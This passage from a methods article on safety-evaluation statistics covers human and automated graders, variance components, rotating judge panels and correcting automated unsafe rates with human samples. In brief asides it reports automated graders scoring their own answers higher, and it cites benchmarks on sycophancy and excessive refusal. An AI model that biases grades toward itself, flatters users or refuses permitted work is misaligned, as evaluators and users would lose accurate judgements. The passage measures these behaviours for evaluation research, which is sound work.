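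That explanation is plausible, but none of the five tests compared trained graders with untrained ones. Several had only two graders, which is too few to estimate well how much severity varies. Training also doesn't always bring the variance close to zero. Among the trained exam graders in the essay study, severity accounted for an estimated 13% of the variance for stories and 8% for emails. The professional translators often disagreed about which errors were major.

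### What a safety evaluation would need to have in common

| Study | What the scores compare | Graders | Variance from interaction with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | 13 to 15 translation systems | Professional translators | Not published |
| Steen and Markert | Four summarizers and a reference | Online workers | Not published |
| Song and colleagues | 30 students | Two exam graders | 14% for stories, 26% for emails |
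| Shavelson and colleagues | 26 to 150 people per test | Trained teachers or veterans | 48% to 82% |

In the invented comparison of chatbots, the model-by-prompt interaction was about 12% of the variance. The figures for people are higher, but people have often practised some tasks and never tried others, while competing chatbots may have learned from much the same text. So the 82% from school science is a poor basis for planning a safety evaluation. When only grades cost money, though, the direction of the advice doesn't depend on the exact figure.

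The results on single grades carry over only if the evaluator is ranking models, not estimating an unsafe rate or judging particular responses. The same person should grade all the models' responses to a prompt, and there should be a reasonable number of graders. Riley and colleagues had the same pool of six or seven people available for single and double grades. An evaluator who saves money by having one person grade everything doesn't have enough graders to meet this condition. New prompts also have to be cheap, as they are when they come from an existing collection.

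Unsafe responses also mustn't be too rare, because many of the flags are false when they are. The closest parallel is Steen and Markert's study of repetition, where most grades were the top score of 7. Grading each item once still worked at least as well as grading it several times. But the systems' average scores ranged from 4.9 to 5.9, so faults were much more common than unsafe responses from a well-behaved chatbot.

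The finding that graders hardly matter would hold only if the graders were trained and had a rubric that breaks the judgement into specific questions, and if the evaluator accepted the rubric's definition of "unsafe". Bentley and colleagues' clinicians, with their 30-item form, come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The DICES crowd and the doctors who graded with a slider don't, and their estimated severity was far from negligible.

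Researchers could use existing safety grades to test the advice. They could repeatedly sample the ratings by Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, drawing either one grade for each of *n* messages or two for each of *n*/2, and see which design ranks the four chatbots more consistently. Because there were only three graders, this couldn't show how the ranking would change with a different panel.

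## What automated graders change

Every design so far has relied on people for all the grades. An *automated grader*, a language model that judges responses in place of a person, costs far less. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 as the price of one human judgement. Messing collected 50,760 automated grades for about $12, or about 40 for one cent.

At that price an evaluator can grade every response many times. But extra grades from the same program don't reduce the severity term in the error formula, $V_g/R$, because an evaluation with one automated grader has $R = 1$. People also take on a new job, measuring how far off the automated grades are.

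### One grader, twelve sets of instructions

An automated grader's severity depends on how the evaluator words its instructions, whereas a person's severity is hard to change. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models answer 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the answers under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim or an overall assessment, and either told the grader that it was an expert or did not. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of these four combinations.

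DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across instructions. Most of that range came from wording alone, since two versions of the same combination could differ by 20.1 percentage points. The third wording produced the highest rate in all four combinations. One difference was that some of the third versions called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" where the first said "senior AI safety evaluator".

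The standard deviation of DeepSeek's 12 rates is 8.8 points, so rewording this one grader's instructions shifts the rate about as much as replacing one human grader with another in the invented pilot. Sampling 400 requests gives a standard error of only about 2 points. As with human graders, much of the distortion cancels when two models are compared under the same wording. The gap between DeepSeek and GLM-5 then has a standard deviation of 3.6 points, but it would be about 10.7 if each model were graded with its own wording. The ranking of closer models still changed, with GLM-5 looking safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some wordings and less safe under others.

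Copyright requests seem to explain most of the change. They make up a quarter of the test, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 or less in every other category. An evaluation of self-harm or weapons might therefore be much less sensitive to wording. Zhang had no human grades, so the study can't show which wording was right. Averaging over several wordings is cheap and makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the average may still be too high or too low.

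### Taking turns

Using several automated graders reduces the severity term, and doing so needn't cost more. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split the variance of a model's scores into four parts: the prompt (which they call the scenario), random variation between responses to the same prompt (the generation), the grader (the judge) and a remainder. If $K$ graders from a pool of $T$ each grade $m$ responses to each of $N$ prompts, the error variance of the average is

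$$\frac{V_p}{N} + \frac{V_r}{Nm} + \frac{V_e}{NmK} + \frac{V_g}{K} \times \frac{T-K}{T-1}$$

where $V_r$ is the variance between responses. The last term disappears when $K = T$, because the researchers treat the pool as the whole population of graders. Using the whole pool on every response multiplies the number of grades, though. Their solution is to have the graders take turns, so that with three graders the first takes prompts 1, 4, 7 and so on.

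In this invented example, grader A scores harm one point too high compared with the panel's average, B agrees with the average and C scores one point too low:

| Prompt | Panel's average | Grader | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | B | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | C | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | A | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | B | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | C | 1 |
| Average | 4.0 | | 4.0 |

Grader A alone would have given an average of 5.0. Having all three graders grade everything would also give 4.0, but would take 18 grades instead of six. The evaluator should shuffle the prompts first, in case every third one is about the same subject.

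Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10 for quality rather than safety. Three models produced ten responses to each, and five automated graders scored them all. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the components were 1.530 for prompts, 0.266 for responses, 0.947 for graders and 1.486 for the remainder. Graders therefore account for 22% of the variance in single scores, close to the estimates for the DICES crowd and the doctors with the slider. These components give the following standard errors:

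| Design | Prompts | Grades | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader scores everything | 80 | 80 | 0.99 |
| Five graders score everything | 16 | 80 | 0.36 |
| A random grader for each prompt | 80 | 80 | 0.23 |
| Five graders take turns | 80 | 80 | 0.20 |
| Five graders score everything | 80 | 400 | 0.16 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from using five graders instead of one. Having the graders take turns is only slightly better than assigning them at random, but it is just as easy.

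This is the rotating design with equal workloads, and the same schedule works for people. If 30 people take turns on 1,200 responses, each grades 40. However, the 30 people are normally a sample, so their severity still contributes $V_g/30$, whereas the five programs are a fixed panel. All five may be too lenient by human standards. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work showing that shared errors can make a large panel worth only a few independent votes.

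Some automated graders also favour their own answers. Qwen gave itself the highest average of the three models (8.02, against 7.91 for GPT-5.2), while GPT-5.2 gave Qwen 6.10 and itself 8.67. Using the same graders for every model doesn't cancel this bias. If the graders take turns, Qwen's grades of its own answers count for only a fifth of its score, and leaving tested models off the panel removes self-grading altogether.

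### A pilot for a few dollars

Automated grades are cheap, so an evaluator can run a much more thorough G-study with them than with human graders. Messing's G-study covered 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three automated graders judged each response under five wordings and three temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is), eight times each.

In the latest revision of the paper, the choice of graders accounts for 43.8% of the variance, differences between responses for 20.8%, the grader-by-response interaction for 16.7% and the grader-by-wording interaction for 12.4%. In the April 2026 version, the grader-by-response interaction accounted for 43.9%. Adding responses averages out this interaction but not the effect of grader choice, so in the April version doubling the responses was the best single improvement, reducing the variance by 38.7%.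 Going down to one grader would have raised the variance by 106%.

Wording on its own contributed less than 5% in the April version, which seems to conflict with Zhang's results. But Messing's wordings were close paraphrases written by a language model, and he calls his estimate a lower bound. In addition, about 94% of the grades were "safe", which leaves few borderline responses for wording to affect.

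Messing suggests that a far smaller pilot, with 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, will usually identify the largest variance component. It takes about 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. He tested this kind of planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by comparing three designs with the same number of calls. One asked each question three times, another asked each question once, and the third used the variance components to choose. The third design covered as many questions as possible and then used the remaining calls for different wordings, which roughly halved the error. The first two stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions in the pool, so the advantage applies mainly when there are enough calls to exhaust the questions. MMLU has an answer key and needs no grader, so this result supports using more questions and wordings but doesn't show how many graders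 to use.

Messing also compared automated grades with those of nine people, who judged which of two countries each of 50 chatbot responses favoured. A single automated set-up matched the majority judgement 76.3% of the time on average, and averaging over graders and temperatures raised this to 80%. The automated grades tended to be less accurate on responses where they varied more (a correlation of −0.68), so it is sensible to have people grade the responses where automated grades vary most.

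### What five models can establish

Better grading can't make a model's safety consistent across tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three *scaffolds*, such as a program that divides a task among several copies of a model. The study collected 60,112 scored responses.

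A generalizability analysis estimated how well a model's average over the benchmarks and set-ups would predict its average over others like them. It used five models because the sixth lacked valid sycophancy results. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the variance between the average scores, meaning that the models' ranking changed from one benchmark to the next. A D-study predicted that tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the set-ups to eight would raise the coefficient only to 0.51.

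The interval is so wide because the coefficient depends on how much models differ, and five models are too few to estimate that. Even if researchers could measure every model perfectly, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from five models would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. The coefficient also changed a lot with small changes to the analysis. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0 with responses that the main analysis had excluded, and 0.37 with a method that could use all six models. The study therefore can't show whether an overall safety score is reliable, and Gringras concludes only that nobody should base a decision to release a model on such a score.

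Five or six models are enough for claims about those models. On the same sycophancy questions, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Each figure rests on hundreds of questions, so the small number of models doesn't make it less reliable. The four benchmarks also measure quite different things, so the low coefficient may mean that "safety" isn't a single quality.

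On three of five tests, measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model graded the open-ended ones, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

### Correcting the average with a human sample

Researchers often have people check a sample of automated grades, as the clinicians in the SAFE-Teen study did. The researchers then report the agreement and use only the automated grades. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this throws away the human grades, which researchers could use to correct the final rate.

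In the simplest version, an automated grader grades all $N$ responses and people grade a random $n$ of them. If $A_i$ is the automated grade and $H_i$ the human one, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - H_i)$$

The first term is the automated unsafe rate, and the second is the average error in the human-graded sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses the same formula to correct for errors made by a program that extracts models' answers.

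Suppose an automated grader flags 24% of 10,000 responses, and people grade a random 400:

| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated: unsafe | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Automated: safe | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| Total | 80 | 320 | 400 |

In this sample, the automated grader flags 25% and people flag 20%, so the automated rate is 5 points too high. The corrected rate is 24% minus 5 points, or 19%. Its standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the 400 human grades alone, so the correction improves precision about as much as 240 extra human grades would.

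A constant bias in the automated grader does not affect the estimate, because the second term subtracts it. The standard error depends on how much the difference between automated and human grades varies across responses. The evaluator can reduce the standard error by replacing each automated verdict with the probability that a person would flag the response. Here, people flag 70% of the responses that the automated grader flags and 3.3% of the others. Using these probabilities for all 10,000 responses gives a rate of 19.3% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is as precise as 800 human grades.

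The human-graded sample has to use the tested model's responses and the final grading instructions, because a grader's errors can differ between models. Changing Zhang's wording moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 24.2 points but GPT-4.1's by at most 2.1.

### How many human grades to buy

Kim derives the number from $R^2$, the squared correlation between the human grades and the predictions from the automated ones. If $n^*$ human grades alone would be precise enough, the number needed alongside $N$ automated grades is

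$$n = \frac{N(1-R^2)}{N/n^* - R^2}$$

With a target equivalent to 200 human grades, this gives:

| $R^2$ | 400 automated grades | 2,000 automated grades | Unlimited automated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 165 | 144 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 36 | 22 | 20 |

The number can't fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, however many automated grades the evaluator adds. A high $R^2$ is also harder to reach than a high rate of agreement. The automated grader in the example matched people on 90% of responses, but $R^2$ was only 0.52.

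Disagreement between human graders limits the $R^2$ an automated grader can reach. The automated grader has no information about which person will grade a response or what mistakes that person will make, so it can predict at most the share of variance that comes from the responses. That share is the single-grader reliability, ICC(2,1). In the invented pilot it is 0.375, so matching 200 human grades would still take at least 125 human grades alongside the automated ones. For the psychiatrists, with a pooled ICC of 0.269, it would take at least 146. An $R^2$ of 0.70, as in Kim's worked case, requires much more consistent human graders.

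Automated grading also stops paying when prompts are expensive, because each additional automated grade needs a new response. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a condition for when the mixed design costs less than human grading, using the prices of the two kinds of grade. Including the price of a prompt, $c_p$, and of a human grade, $c_h$, the same square-root reasoning shows that automated grades save money only if

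$$\frac{c_p}{c_h} < \frac{R^2}{1-R^2}$$

when automated grades themselves are nearly free. If a human grade costs $5 and a prompt $1, any $R^2$ above 0.17 is enough. If a prompt costs $10, $R^2$ has to exceed 0.67, and below that it is cheaper to have people grade every response.

The savings can be small in practice. *The RAT* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, combined automated grades with 200 human-graded samples, but the automated grades carried little information because the graders had high false-positive rates. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tried to get more information from each automated grade by keeping the probability that the model assigned to each category. On 150 hate-speech comments, this saved about 6% of the human labels with Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% with Qwen3-32B and almost none with GPT-5.6 Luna.

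### Choosing which responses people grade

People can grade a larger share of some kinds of response than others, as long as the evaluator weights the results to match. Kim gives an example with two equally large groups of responses, one with an $R^2$ of 0.8 and the other with an $R^2$ of 0.3. The best design takes 33 human grades from the first group and 61 from the second. The savings over equal sampling are modest, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim tried.

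They are much larger when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are unsafe, and the automated grader flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 3% of the safe ones. It then flags 387 responses. With 1,000 human grades, all assumed correct, the standard errors are:

| Use of 1,000 human grades | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, no automated grades | 0.31 points |
| Random sample, simple correction | 0.53 points |
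| Random sample, correction with predicted chances | 0.28 points |
| All 387 flagged responses and 613 of the others | 0.16 points |

The simple correction is worse than ignoring the automated grader, because false flags add more noise than correct flags remove. Using the flags to choose what people read halves the standard error. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends first using automated scores to organize a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they prove worth their full cost.

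Like selective regrading, the last design can fail to reveal that the automated grader missed unsafe responses, and this weakness doesn't show up in the standard error. Slightly more than half the time, the 613 unflagged responses will contain no unsafe ones, and the estimate will be 0.9%.

### Mistakes in the human grades

All these methods treat the human grades as correct. If they aren't, the corrected rate approaches the rate that people would have reported if they had graded everything. In the earlier example, human graders made a true rate of 1% look like 3.9%, so adding automated grades would only narrow the interval around 3.9%.

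Weighting can greatly increase the effect of a few human mistakes. In the design with 387 flagged and 613 unflagged responses, each unflagged response represents nearly 16. If people wrongly grade 18 of the 613 as unsafe, those mistakes add almost 3 percentage points to the unsafe rate. Having two more people regrade only the unflagged responses that were graded unsafe takes fewer than 40 extra grades and, if mistakes are independent, reduces the added bias to about 0.2 points. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) describes a more general method that corrects for random mistakes by using several possibly wrong human labels per item.

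If people and the automated grader share a misreading of the policy, their grades match and the correction subtracts nothing. Wang and Li acknowledge that human correction can't remove systematic errors in the human labels.

Differences in severity among the people who grade the sample also add to the standard error. In the earlier example, 400 human grades and 10,000 automated ones gave a standard error of 1.6 points, but that figure ignores these differences. If three people whose severity varied as much as in the pilot supplied the 400 grades, the standard error would be about 6.0 points. If 40 such people graded ten responses each, it would be 2.2. Once an automated grader covers the prompts, the best use of more money for human grading is often to recruit more graders.
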